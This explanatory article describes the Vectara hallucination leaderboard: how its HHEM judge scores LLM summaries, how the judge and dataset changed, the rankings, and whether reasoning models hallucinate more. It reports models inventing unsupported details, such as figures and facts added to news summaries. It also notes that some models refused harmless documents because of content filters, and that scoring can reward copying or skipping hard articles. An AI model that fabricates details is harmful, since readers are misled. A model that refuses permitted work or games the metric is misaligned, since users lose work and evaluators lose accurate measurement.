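# The Vectara hallucination leaderboard: how it works, what it has found and how it has changed since 2023

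## What the leaderboard measures and how it began in November 2023

The Vectara hallucination leaderboard is a public table that ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how often their summaries include material that the source document doesn't support. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software to businesses, launched it in November 2023 and publishes it on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Every language model gets the same documents and the same instruction to summarize them. A much smaller model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores how well each document supports its summary. The leaderboard's main figure is the percentage of summaries that fail this check.

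On the leaderboard, a hallucination is a statement in a summary that the source document contradicts or does not support, even if the statement is true. Vectara's *HHEM v2* gives the example of a source that reads "I had a burger for lunch" and a summary that adds that Apollo 11 put astronauts on the moon. The addition is true, but it is a hallucination because the source does not support it. In its notes on a later version of the judge, Vectara applies the same rule to sources that are wrong. If the source gives Berlin as the capital of France, a summary that gives Paris instead contains a hallucination.

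The Prompt's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a critical newsletter item, asked soon after the launch whether a summary that says "Madrid, capital of Spain" is at fault when the article says only "Madrid". By Vectara's definition it is, even though the addition looks harmless. This strictness makes more sense in a business setting. A firm that changed its price list yesterday wants answers from the new list, and a model that fills in a price from its training data has failed even if that price was right last week.

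### Why Vectara tests summaries

Metz covered the launch for The New York Times in *Chatbots May ‘Hallucinate’ More Often Than Many Realize*. According to DT Next's reprint, *Beware*, Vectara was then a 30-person start-up in Palo Alto with $28.5 million in seed funding, and its founders had come from Google. Vectara's service searches a customer's emails, documents and other files, then has a language model write an answer from what it finds. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

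Simon Hughes, a researcher and machine-learning engineer at the company, led the project. *Tell HN* (Sadiq, 2023) reposts a tribute that credits him with early work on vector search, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that software can find the ones closest to a query. Hughes died of natural causes the same month the leaderboard came out. Vectara had released the judge as the Hallucination Evaluation Model and added his name afterwards.

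Hughes's team chose summaries because a checker can compare each one with its complete source. To measure how often a chatbot gets arbitrary questions wrong, Hughes told the Times, "you would have to look at all of the world's information." Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), the explanatory page on GitHub, adds that outsiders do not know what data each model trained on, and that a detector working without a reference text would presumably have to be at least as large as the models under test. A detector given the source document needs a good grasp of English but very little knowledge of the world.

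The other reason for testing summarization was its role in RAG. In Vectara's main launch post, *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Hughes compared a chatbot working from memory to a student in a closed-book exam. A RAG system is like an open-book exam, because the language model reads what the search step has found and condenses it into an answer. A summarization test therefore also tests this reading step, a claim Hughes limited to cases where the search results are accurate. That seems right, though a live RAG system usually has to answer a particular question from several passages, while the leaderboard asks for a general summary of one.

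Vectara also claimed on the GitHub page that summarizing is a "good analogue" for how truthful a model is overall. It offered no evidence for this, and the researchers told the Times that hallucination rates may be higher on other tasks.

Vectara had a commercial stake in the results. According to the second launch post, *Measuring Hallucinations in RAG Systems* (Connelly, 2023), it was using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write answers for its customers. It also planned to build its own summarizing models, which would make it a competitor of the companies it was ranking.

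### From a thousand documents to a percentage

Vectara began with about 1,000 documents, most of them from the CNN / Daily Mail corpus, a collection of news articles often used in summarization research. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Vectara and three universities, lists BBC News and Wikipedia among the other sources and gives the median document length as about 217 words. A quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer, so some were only a sentence or two long.

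Vectara told each model that it was a chatbot answering questions from data and must stick to the text of the passage. It then asked for a concise summary covering the core information and appended the document. A later copy of Vectara's GitHub page specifies a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible.

The judge at launch, now known as HHEM-1.0, was a classifier with 184 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Llama 2 70B, one of the models it judged, has 70 billion. Vectara built HHEM-1.0 on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, and trained it first to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then on public datasets labeled for factual consistency. HHEM-1.0 scores a summary against its source from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported), and a score below 0.5 indicates a likely hallucination.

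In Vectara's published sample scores, the pair "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" correctly scores close to 0. The example comes from the launch test, where a model made this swap when summarizing an article on the boxer Manny Pacquiao. Another pair rewrites a man who "walks into a bar and buys a drink" as a bloke who "swigs alcohol at a pub". HHEM-1.0 gives it 0.61, a passing score, and Vectara presents it as a positive example. But the source mentions neither alcohol nor swallowing, so a strict reader of Vectara's own definition could fail it.

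HHEM-1.0 could also process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the document and summary together. A quarter of the documents were longer than 424 words, and a typical summary added about 80, so a sizeable minority of pairs probably exceeded the limit. Vectara did not explain in the launch post how it handled them. Later versions of HHEM removed the limit.

Some models refused some documents. Vectara said that none of the material was inappropriate, but a passing mention of violence or of a porn site in a news story was enough to set off a content filter. To keep the comparison fair, it scored every model only on the documents that all of them had summarized, and there were 831 of these. The three rates in the table are then:

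- hallucination rate = 100 × (counted summaries that HHEM judges to contain a hallucination) ÷ (counted summaries)
- factual consistency rate = 100 − hallucination rate
- answer rate = 100 × (documents the model summarized) ÷ (documents it received)

The factual consistency rate appeared as "accuracy" in the first version of the table. At launch, the hallucination rate covered 831 of the roughly 1,000 documents, while the answer rate covered all of them. Tamber and colleagues report that a response of five words or fewer counts as a refusal.

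If Vectara applied the rule literally, the common set would shrink each time a new model refused something. Yet the GitHub page still listed 831 in April 2025, when the table had well over a hundred models. Vectara may have frozen the original set, or nobody may have updated the text.

An example from the launch post shows what counts as a hallucination. The source is a short police report about plants found in a warehouse near Ashbourne, in what officers called "an elaborate grow house", and the arrest of a man in his late 40s. PaLM, a Google model, wrote that police had arrested the man after finding cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. The source mentions neither cannabis nor any value. Cannabis is a reasonable guess from "grow house", but the £100,000 figure is invented. HHEM gives a single verdict on the whole summary, so the two additions together count as one hallucinated summary,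 and either alone would have counted the same.

Vectara (2023), in its press release of 6 November, said that the judge measured both the frequency and the severity of hallucinations, but the leaderboard's rate captures only frequency. For example, PaLM-Chat, the conversational version of PaLM, was given a single sentence saying that Veeru Devgan is an Indian stunt choreographer and film director. It returned a paragraph of biography that credited him with a film someone else directed and identified his brother as his son. In the hallucination rate, that paragraph counts the same as a stray "capital of Spain" would, if the judge flagged it.

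### The first results

The launch table covered eleven models, with results as of 1 November 2023. These seven show its range:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average summary length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 3.0% | 100% | 81.1 words |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 3.5% | 99.6% | 84.1 words |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 5.1% | 99.9% | 84.9 words |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 8.5% | 99.3% | 87.5 words |
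| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 9.4% | 98.7% | 96.1 words |
| PaLM (Google) | 12.1% | 92.4% | 36.2 words |
| PaLM-Chat (Google) | 27.2% | 88.8% | 221.1 words |

GPT-4's 3.0% hallucination rate corresponds to 25 of the 831 summaries and GPT-3.5's 3.5% to 29, so GPT-4 led by about four summaries. It led PaLM-Chat by about 200. PaLM-Chat's average summary was longer than the median source document, which fits Hughes's remark that the model often added a lot of information from outside the source.

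Hughes noticed that some of the models with the lowest answer rates also had some of the highest hallucination rates. If the total is taken as 1,000 documents, the nine non-Google models refused at most 53 between them. Vectara dropped 169, so at least 116 must have been dropped because one of Google's two PaLM models declined them. Google's filters therefore largely determined which documents remained in the common set.

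The choice of document set could affect close rankings. GPT-4 Turbo, which Vectara added later in November, tied with GPT-4 at 3.0%. Both models had summarized every document, so Vectara could also compare them on the full set, where Turbo was about 0.3% worse.

All of these figures depend on the judge. To show that it was competitive, Vectara compared it with four published detectors on existing benchmarks for telling faithful text from unfaithful text. On the TRUE benchmark it scored 0.872 on AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faithful example a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. The runner-up, TrueTeacher, scored 0.864. On the SummaC benchmark, HHEM-1.0 had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. It scored 0.764, against 0.745 for AlignScore.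 It also led on a ranking test from the company Anyscale, with 86.7% against 85.2%.

The lead was narrow, and it disappeared on the part of TRUE that covers summaries, which are what the leaderboard tests. HHEM-1.0 scored 0.850 there, behind TrueTeacher (0.868) and AlignScore (0.854). For SummaC, Vectara also tuned each detector's cut-off separately for each dataset, as the benchmark's protocol requires, whereas Vectara's documentation for the judge recommends a single cut-off of 0.5.

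A balanced accuracy of 0.764 is modest. A detector could reach it by catching about 76% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagging about 24% of faithful ones. HHEM-1.0 cannot have behaved that way on the leaderboard, because false alarms alone would have pushed GPT-4's hallucination rate far above 3.0%. If HHEM-1.0 made errors at a similar overall rate there, most of them must have been missed hallucinations, though only a comparison with human readers can show how many it missed.

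### Early objections and the move to Hugging Face

Vectara was using one model to grade others, and James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Times that the detector "could be fooled — or hallucinate itself." Vectara defended the approach on the GitHub page, mostly on practical grounds. A large human evaluation would be done once and would quickly go out of date, whereas the company could rerun the detector for every new release and share it with anyone who wanted to check the results. Vectara also argued that detecting hallucinations is much easier than building a model free of them, and that a judge model is a good proxy for human raters as long as its ratings correlate highly with theirs. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on that correlation, and in November 2023 the main evidence for it was the benchmark scores.

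Other readers asked whether a model could win by refusing to answer or by writing almost nothing. Vectara replied that it had filtered out such responses by scoring only the documents that every model summarized. This solves the problem of refusals but only partly solves that of brevity, since a single cautious sentence still counts as a summary and leaves less room for error than a full paragraph. The table lists average summary length, so readers can see when a model might be benefiting from brevity. In the launch results, PaLM wrote by far the shortest summaries but had the second-worst hallucination rate.

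Vectara conceded that a program could score 100% by pasting sentences from the source into its summary, because it would add nothing of its own. But the company said that the leaderboard measures factual consistency, and that the quality of a summary needs a separate test. The Prompt argued that the method also favours models that stay close to the original wording over models that paraphrase. This cannot be checked against the launch table, which does not show how much of each summary a model copied. Still, the scoring does create an incentive to copy, and a model can have a low hallucination rate while writing dull or badly chosen summaries.

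The Times reported that chatbots invented information "at least 3% of the time", and as much as 27%. These figures are the share of summaries with at least one hallucination, so the share of individual statements that were wrong would normally be lower. Google declined to comment for the story. An Anthropic spokesperson said that avoiding hallucinations was one of the company's core goals.

By early January 2024 the leaderboard also had an interactive version on Hugging Face. eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation (H2EM) Model Leaderboard* (2024) described it as using 1,006 documents, with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in the lead with hallucination rates of about 3%. In a guide that Hugging Face (2024) published on 12 January, Vectara said it wanted the new version to let other people submit models. A user adds a model to a queue. The software has the model summarize the documents and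 calculates its answer rate and average summary length, then runs HHEM on the summaries and posts the other two rates to the table. Users could also rerun an evaluation themselves. The guide describes the evaluation dataset as private, although Vectara had put the launch documents and every model's summaries in a public file on GitHub two months earlier.

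## What changed when the judge and the documents were replaced

The leaderboard has gone through two major revisions. In the second half of 2024, Vectara introduced a new judge and kept the original dataset. In November 2025, it replaced the documents and the prompt and changed how it handled refusals. Several models were scored both before and after a revision, and their results show that a hallucination rate can depend heavily on the test. For example, GPT-5 at its high-effort setting scored 1.4% in August 2025 and about 15% on the new dataset.

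### The versions of HHEM

| Judge | Released | Role on the leaderboard | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | November 2023 | Scored the launch table | Anyone |
| HHEM-2.0 | April 2024 | Apparently none | Vectara's customers |
| HHEM-2.1 | Second half of 2024 | Scored the table until at least August 2025 | Vectara's customers |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Together with HHEM-2.1 | None, according to Vectara | Anyone |
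| HHEM-2.3 | By May 2026 | Scored the table in May 2026 | Vectara's customers |

HHEM-2.0 removed the 512-token limit of HHEM-1.0 and added French and German. Vectara also calibrated HHEM-2.0's scores, unlike those of HHEM-1.0. A score of 0.8 should therefore correspond to an 80% chance that the source supports the summary, and a score below the usual cut-off of 0.5 means that a hallucination is more likely than not.

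The leaderboard moved from HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.1. Vectara's announcement, *HHEM 2.1*, illustrates the difference with a passage about the film *Boyhood*. The passage describes the plot and names some of the actors, but no director or writer. A summary of it names a director and two writers. HHEM-1.0 gave this summary 0.9788, close to a perfect score, while HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.2576. The passage is only a few lines long, so the token limit didn't cause HHEM-1.0's mistake.

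Alongside HHEM-2.1, Vectara released HHEM-2.1-Open, a separate model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download and use commercially. It has 110 million parameters, fewer than HHEM-1.0, and runs on an ordinary desktop processor. Accounts differ on which of the two scored the leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, wrote in 2025 that it was the open version, but the GitHub page listed the commercial one, and Vectara's staff also named that one when a user asked.

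That user was lema-balerion, writing in the Hugging Face discussion *Unable to repro Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct results + Inconsistent behavior when running locally*. Two runs of the leaderboard's own code on identical summaries gave Llama 3.1 8B hallucination rates of 10.2% and 89.9%. Vectara's staff explained that the code was meant for the commercial judge. Once the user loaded HHEM-2.1-Open in the recommended way, the rate settled at 2.98%, against an official 5.4%. The staff had warned of "slightly different results", but 2.98% is only a little over half the official rate. Some of the gap may come from the summaries, if the user generated new ones. Still, the gap suggests that the commercial version did the official scoring, and that a rerun with the open version can't be expected to reproduce the published numbers.

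HHEM-2.3 widened the gap between the model Vectara uses and the one it releases for free. It covers 11 languages and handles long documents better. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compared it with HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth, a public collection of model outputs in which people have marked the hallucinations. On the news summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated ones at every document length tested, while HHEM-2.1-Open never caught more than 37.7%. The open model's median score for a hallucinated summary was at least 0.643, which counts as a pass.

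Vectara was promoting its paid product here, but the numbers also reflect poorly on its free one. The evidence on document length is less consistent. On transcripts of media interviews, HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% when the source was longer than 4,608 characters, while HHEM-2.3 stayed at about 78%. On transcripts of council meetings, both judges did better with the longer sources. The 4,608-character cutoff is only about 800 words, so neither result shows how HHEM-2.3 performs on the longest articles in the new dataset, which are thousands of words long.

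### The same summaries under a new judge

Six models from the launch table allow a fairly clean comparison of HHEM-1.0 and HHEM-2.1:

| Model | HHEM-1.0, November 2023 | HHEM-2.1, August 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

For all six, the answer rate and the average summary length are the same in both tables to the last digit. Llama 2 7B, for instance, answered 99.6% of the time and averaged 119.9 words in Vectara's launch table and again in the August 2025 table. New runs of six models would almost certainly have moved some of these figures. Vectara had stored the launch summaries, and it very likely passed the same ones to the new judge. (PaLM and GPT-4 Turbo are missing from the comparison because their summary lengths did change.)

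The number of counted documents had probably changed too, although the GitHub page still gave it as 831. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, which reported the August 2025 results, gives some rates to more decimal places. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.795%, which matches 8 summaries out of 1,006 but no whole number out of 831. The other precise rates, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.69% for GPT-4 Turbo, match 15 and 17 out of 1,006. The full original dataset had 1,006 documents, and the Llama 3.1 rerun on Hugging Face used the same number. Vectara seems to have dropped the common set without updating the description.

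The added documents affect the comparison, but they can't explain the results by themselves. GPT-4 had 25 hallucinated summaries out of 831 under HHEM-1.0 and about 18 out of 1,006 under HHEM-2.1. Adding documents cannot reduce the count, so HHEM-2.1 must have passed at least seven summaries that HHEM-1.0 had failed. Claude 2's count rose from about 71 to about 174. If the two judges had agreed on the original 831 summaries, the 103 extra hallucinations would all have to come from the roughly 168 added documents. Claude 2 would then have hallucinated on 61% of the added documents but only 8.5% of the original ones, which is hard to believe.

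Vectara's leaderboard files on Hugging Face include a second, slightly smaller copy of the documents, labeled "revised", so Vectara may have edited or removed some documents before rescoring. If it had edited or removed many, though, the average summary lengths would probably have changed.

Under HHEM-2.1, the rates of the two OpenAI models roughly halved and those of Claude 2 and Llama 2 7B doubled, so the new judge was neither consistently stricter nor consistently more lenient than HHEM-1.0. Claude 2's rate was about three times GPT-4's at launch and nearly ten times GPT-4's under the new judge. The ranking of these six models hardly changed (the two smaller Llama models swapped places), but the gaps between them did. Rates from 2023 therefore can't be converted by multiplying them by a single factor.

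HHEM-2.1 is probably more accurate than HHEM-1.0 for these models, judging by its open version. Tamber and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 64.4% for HHEM-2.1-Open and 53.4% for HHEM-1.0 on RAGTruth's summaries. On a set of meeting summaries written by language models, the figures were 69.4% and 56.5%. HHEM-1.0 scored slightly higher only on summaries by systems that predate ChatGPT.

Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open partly on RAGTruth's training data, which complicates the RAGTruth result. That data includes labeled outputs from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and all three Llama 2 models, but none from Claude 2. If the commercial judge was trained on the same examples, its training data included human verdicts on outputs from five of the six models in the table. This may have made it more accurate on those models, or it may have led it to treat a certain writing style as a sign of faithfulness. Vectara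 keeps the training details confidential, so an outsider can't tell which.

### Longer documents and a stricter prompt

By August 2025 the original dataset had become too easy to separate the best models. The top 25 had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.9%, a difference of about 13 hallucinated summaries. GPT-5 at high effort had only about five fewer than GPT-3.5, a much older and weaker model. At a rate of 1.5% on 1,006 documents, the margin of error from chance alone is roughly 0.75 percentage points either way, so most of the order at the top meant very little. Vectara gave this clustering as a reason for building a new dataset.

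The new dataset has more than 7,700 articles, of which Vectara classifies 3,792 as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. The articles cover technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. The longest run to 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words according to the GitHub page. The shortest has 50 words, and at least a quarter of the original documents were shorter than that.

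Vectara's example of an easy text is a news feature in which the writer recalls a first panic attack at 19. Its example of a hard one is a passage from a signal processor's reference manual that explains which of sixteen input pins set the order in which the chip tries its boot modes, which set the width of the data bus, and which are reserved and should be pulled down. A summary of the feature can be vague and still faithful, but a summary of the manual has to get every range of pin numbers right.

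The new prompt differs from the old one by more than Vectara's phrase "differs slightly" suggests. Under the new prompt, the model must not infer anything or use its internal knowledge. PaLM's guess, when the leaderboard launched, that an "elaborate grow house" contained cannabis would clearly break that rule. The prompt also limits the summary to 20% of the original's length. For a document of 217 words, the median in the original dataset, that would allow 43 words, about half of what GPT-4 used on average. The prompt also includes a sentence the model can use to decline if the text is unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. The cut-off stayed at 0.5.

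These models appear both in the August 2025 table and in results on the new dataset:

| Model | Original dataset | New dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic (Snowflake) | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 4.8% | above 10% |
| GPT-5, high effort (OpenAI) | 1.4% | about 15% |

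HHEM-2.1 had widened the gaps between the launch models, but the new dataset changed the ranking. On the original dataset, GPT-5 had hallucinated in about six fewer summaries than GPT-4.1. On the new one, its hallucination rate was more than nine percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's, a difference of over 700 articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate barely changed, which was enough to put it in first place when Vectara announced the results. With so many articles, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for gaps of this size. GPT-4.1's rate of 5.6% has a margin of error of about half a point.

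Vectara attributes the higher rates to longer and harder articles. Its breakdown of the new results supports this, since rates are higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tend to rise with length. But the prompt changed at the same time, and the judge may have as well. In the announcement, Vectara says only that it used its commercial HHEM. The GitHub page listed HHEM-2.1 in August 2025 and HHEM-2.3 by May 2026. A judge that catches more hallucinations would raise the rates even on the old documents. The old summaries are public, so anyone with access to Vectara's service could measure this effect by scoring them again with HHEM-2.3.

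### Refusals and the changed denominator

At launch, Vectara counted only the documents that all models had summarized, which was no longer practical with more than a hundred models. On the new dataset, it divides each model's number of hallucinated summaries by the number of documents that model summarized. This keeps far more data, but two models may have summarized different articles, and a model that refuses the difficult ones gets an easier test. Vectara acknowledges this and tells readers to look at the answer rate as well.

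Snowflake Arctic shows how much can depend on it. On the original dataset it answered every time. In the leaderboard's March 2026 table it had a hallucination rate of 4.3%, better than GPT-4.1's, but it had summarized only 62.7% of the articles. Nobody knows how it would have done on the other 37.3%. Suppose it had hallucinated on 20% of them. Its rate over the whole dataset would then be:

0.627 × 4.3% + 0.373 × 20% ≈ 10.2%

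The 20% is only an assumption. The overall rate could be anywhere from 2.7%, if every missing summary had been faithful, to 40%, if none had. Assuming GPT-4.1 refused almost no articles, Arctic would have a higher overall rate than GPT-4.1 if it hallucinated on more than about 8% of the articles it skipped. It could plausibly exceed 8% if those were mostly long or technical articles, on which models generally do worse.

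For most models the problem is much smaller. Vectara limited its charts of the best models to those that answered at least 95% of the time. A model with a 3.3% rate and a 95% answer rate would rise only to about 4.1% under the same 20% assumption. That could change the order of models with similar rates, but it wouldn't make a good result bad. The full table has no such filter, so sorting it by hallucination rate alone makes Arctic look better than it should.

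### A private test

The original documents, the summaries and the first judge (HHEM-1.0) were all public. A developer could have generated several summaries of each document, scored them with the judge and trained a model on the ones that passed, though there is no evidence that anyone did. Many of the documents also came from a well-known news collection that was probably in the training data of many models. Vectara reasonably keeps the new dataset private to stop developers from fitting their models to it. It still has to send the articles to developers' servers to test models that run only there, but using them for training would now take deliberate effort.

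Because the new articles are private, outsiders can no longer check the results. At the launch, anyone could look up the grow-house summary and decide whether "cannabis" was a fair inference. GPT-5's rate of about 15% corresponds to more than 1,100 flagged summaries, and no one outside Vectara can compare them with their sources to see how many contain a real error. Outsiders can run HHEM-2.1-Open on their own documents, but it misses many of the hallucinations that HHEM-2.3 catches. They can also pay to use HHEM-2.3, but they still won't have the articles. Vectara could restore some openness by releasing a few hundred articles with their summaries and scores, and then retiring those articles from the test.

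### Which scores can be compared

Scores from the same table are comparable if the answer rates are high and the gap is larger than chance would produce, but scores from different versions are not, even for the same model. The lowest rate on the leaderboard fell from 3.0% at launch to 0.6% in August 2025, but half of that 2.4-point drop came from the change of test. GPT-4's rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8% over the same period with what were almost certainly the same summaries. The other half reflects better models, as shown by the gap between GPT-4 at 1.8% and the leader at 0.6% in the August table. The rise in the leader's rate to 3.3% in November 2025 doesn't mean that models had become less reliable.

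The old scores remain useful for comparing older models with one another, and Vectara has kept the HHEM-1.0 table in an archived copy of the GitHub project. When Vectara moved to the new dataset, it left out models it thought were no longer widely used. If a model appears only in the older tables, readers cannot work out what it would score today.

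## What the rankings show across developers and kinds of model

In May 2026, the top of the leaderboard was mostly small, cheap or fairly old models, and the flagship models of the biggest developers ranked well below them. *LLM Benchmarks for Text Extraction & Summarization (2026)*, a buyer's guide from the company ofox.ai, gives the ten lowest hallucination rates in Vectara's table of 11 May 2026:

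| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| finix_s1_32b (Ant Group) | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 3.3% | 99.5% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 3.7% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 4.1% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 4.4% | 97.4% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 4.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 4.8% | 99.9% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 5.1% | 99.3% |
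| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp (DeepSeek) | 5.3% | 96.6% |

The guide labels these as results on the original dataset, but Flash-Lite's 3.3% matches its rate on the new dataset, so the table must show results on the new one.

Finix, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, has the only clear lead in the table. It is 1.3 percentage points, or about 100 articles, ahead of GPT-5.4 nano, while most other models next to each other in the ranking are close enough to count as ties. Finix also led the August 2025 table on the original dataset, with a hallucination rate of 0.6%. Phi-4's fourth place is doubtful because the model skipped almost a fifth of the articles.

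The better-known models had rates two to four times as high as most of these. CodingFleet (2026), using the same month's results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 10.8% and three Claude models from Anthropic: Haiku 4.5 at 9.8%, Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6% and Opus 4.7 at 12.0%. The more expensive Claude models had higher rates, the reverse of what a buyer might expect. Vectara had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

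### How models are added

The leaderboard grew from eleven models at launch to 161 in August 2025, then restarted with a shorter list on the new dataset. Vectara accesses most models through public interfaces run by their developers or by hosting companies such as Together AI and Replicate. It downloads many smaller models from Hugging Face and runs them itself.

Some entries are the same model with different settings. The August 2025 table has separate rows for GPT-5 at high and minimal effort, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. For other models, the setting appears only in the notes below the table. Vectara ran IBM's Granite 3.2 models with thinking switched on and the Qwen3 models with it switched off, so the Qwen3 results don't show how those models perform when reasoning. For Apple's OpenELM, Vectara added "A concise summary is as follows" to the end of the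 prompt.

Vectara has also ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which belongs to a line of models it builds for customers. In August 2025 the model was fifth, with a hallucination rate of 0.9% and an answer rate of 100%. It had about three more hallucinated summaries than the model in first place. Vectara had a conflict of interest because it chose the documents, owned the judge and sold the model, although nothing suggests that this altered the score. A company can also tune its model to suit its own detector, even without meaning to. According to the GitHub page, none of the models was trained on the judge's output, but other parts of that page were probably out of date. An outside test of Mockingbird with a different judge would be more convincing. Mockingbird was not among the ten best models on the new dataset in May 2026.

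### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

A reasoning model produces intermediate working before its final answer. IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025), a summary of New York Times reporting, described such models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek as hallucinating more than earlier systems, and cited rates as high as 79% on one test. That test can't have been Vectara's, because the highest rate on its leaderboard in August 2025 was 29.9%, for Falcon 7B, a small, old model. But a few months earlier, Vectara's own test of DeepSeek-R1 had helped raise the question of whether reasoning models hallucinate more.

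R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3% on the original dataset, against 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model. In Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, the company lined up R1 and V3 with three similar pairs, and in all four the reasoning model did worse. The August 2025 table allows four more comparisons, which point the other way or nowhere. All of these rates come from the original dataset and HHEM-2.1:

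| Comparison | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 3.0% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1-0528 (later versions) | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 6.8% | 5.1% |
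| GPT-5, minimal and high effort | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The best evidence on the effect of reasoning comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-5, because each model's rows differ only in the reasoning setting. Turning on Claude's thinking changed the result by about one summary in a thousand. GPT-5 had about 35 fewer hallucinated summaries at high effort than at minimal effort, a gap much too large to be chance. But o4-mini did slightly better at its default setting than at high effort, with a default hallucination rate of 4.6%.

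The other rows compare different models. QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B have the same number of parameters, but QwQ was trained differently and wrote summaries about three times as long (201.5 words against 67.9). R1 and V3 also differ in their training. In DeepSeek's later versions, the reasoning model's hallucination rate fell by almost half and the non-reasoning model's doubled. This closed the gap between them, which makes it hard to attribute the earlier difference to reasoning itself. o3-mini at high effort, also a reasoning model, came fourth in the whole table with 0.8%, while OpenAI's larger o3 had 6.8%.

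Vectara also tested whether DeepSeek R1's reasoning was causing its errors. It put the reasoning R1 had produced for each document into DeepSeek V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary. If faulty reasoning were the cause, V3 should have repeated some of the errors. Its hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than without R1's reasoning. When Vectara instead told V3 to "think step-by-step", the rate dropped to 1.5%. Compared with V3's original result, the first change is about six summaries and could be chance, but the second is about 24. The experiment suggests that most of R1's hallucinations arise when it writes up its answer, though its reasoning may still contribute, since V3 may have ignored bad steps that R1 would have followed.

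The details R1 adds are often true. Given a two-line text about the television show *Weekly Idol* and its hosts, R1 correctly called it a South Korean show, though the text doesn't mention the country. R1 also inferred cannabis from the police report about the "elaborate grow house", as PaLM had in 2023.

To see how common such additions were, Vectara drew 50 documents on which HHEM had passed one model's summary and failed the other's, and five people reviewed both summaries of each. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They classed 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's as benign, meaning that world knowledge or common sense supports the addition and a reader would accept it. That leaves 13 non-benign cases for R1 and 12 for V3, though the leaderboard's definition counts benign additions as hallucinations too. These counts don't give overall hallucination rates, because Vectara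 picked only documents on which HHEM's verdicts differed, but they fit its explanation that R1 is "overhelping". Vectara suspected that R1's training caused this but had no direct evidence.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge. In an earlier post, *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara scored the same summaries with a Google method that averages the verdicts of large language models. R1 still did worse than V3, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of nearly 4. The order of o1 and GPT-4o reversed, with o1 doing slightly better under every combination of judges. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning models in general hallucinate more.

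That post also attributes R1's high rate to the spread of its scores. The median HHEM score was nearly the same for both models (0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3), but R1's scores had a standard deviation of 0.23, against 0.06 for V3. Most of R1's summaries therefore scored well, but a minority scored much lower. The standard deviation given for V3 can't be quite right, however. If 3.9% of its summaries scored below 0.5 and the mean was 0.92, as Vectara reports, the standard deviation must be at least 0.08.

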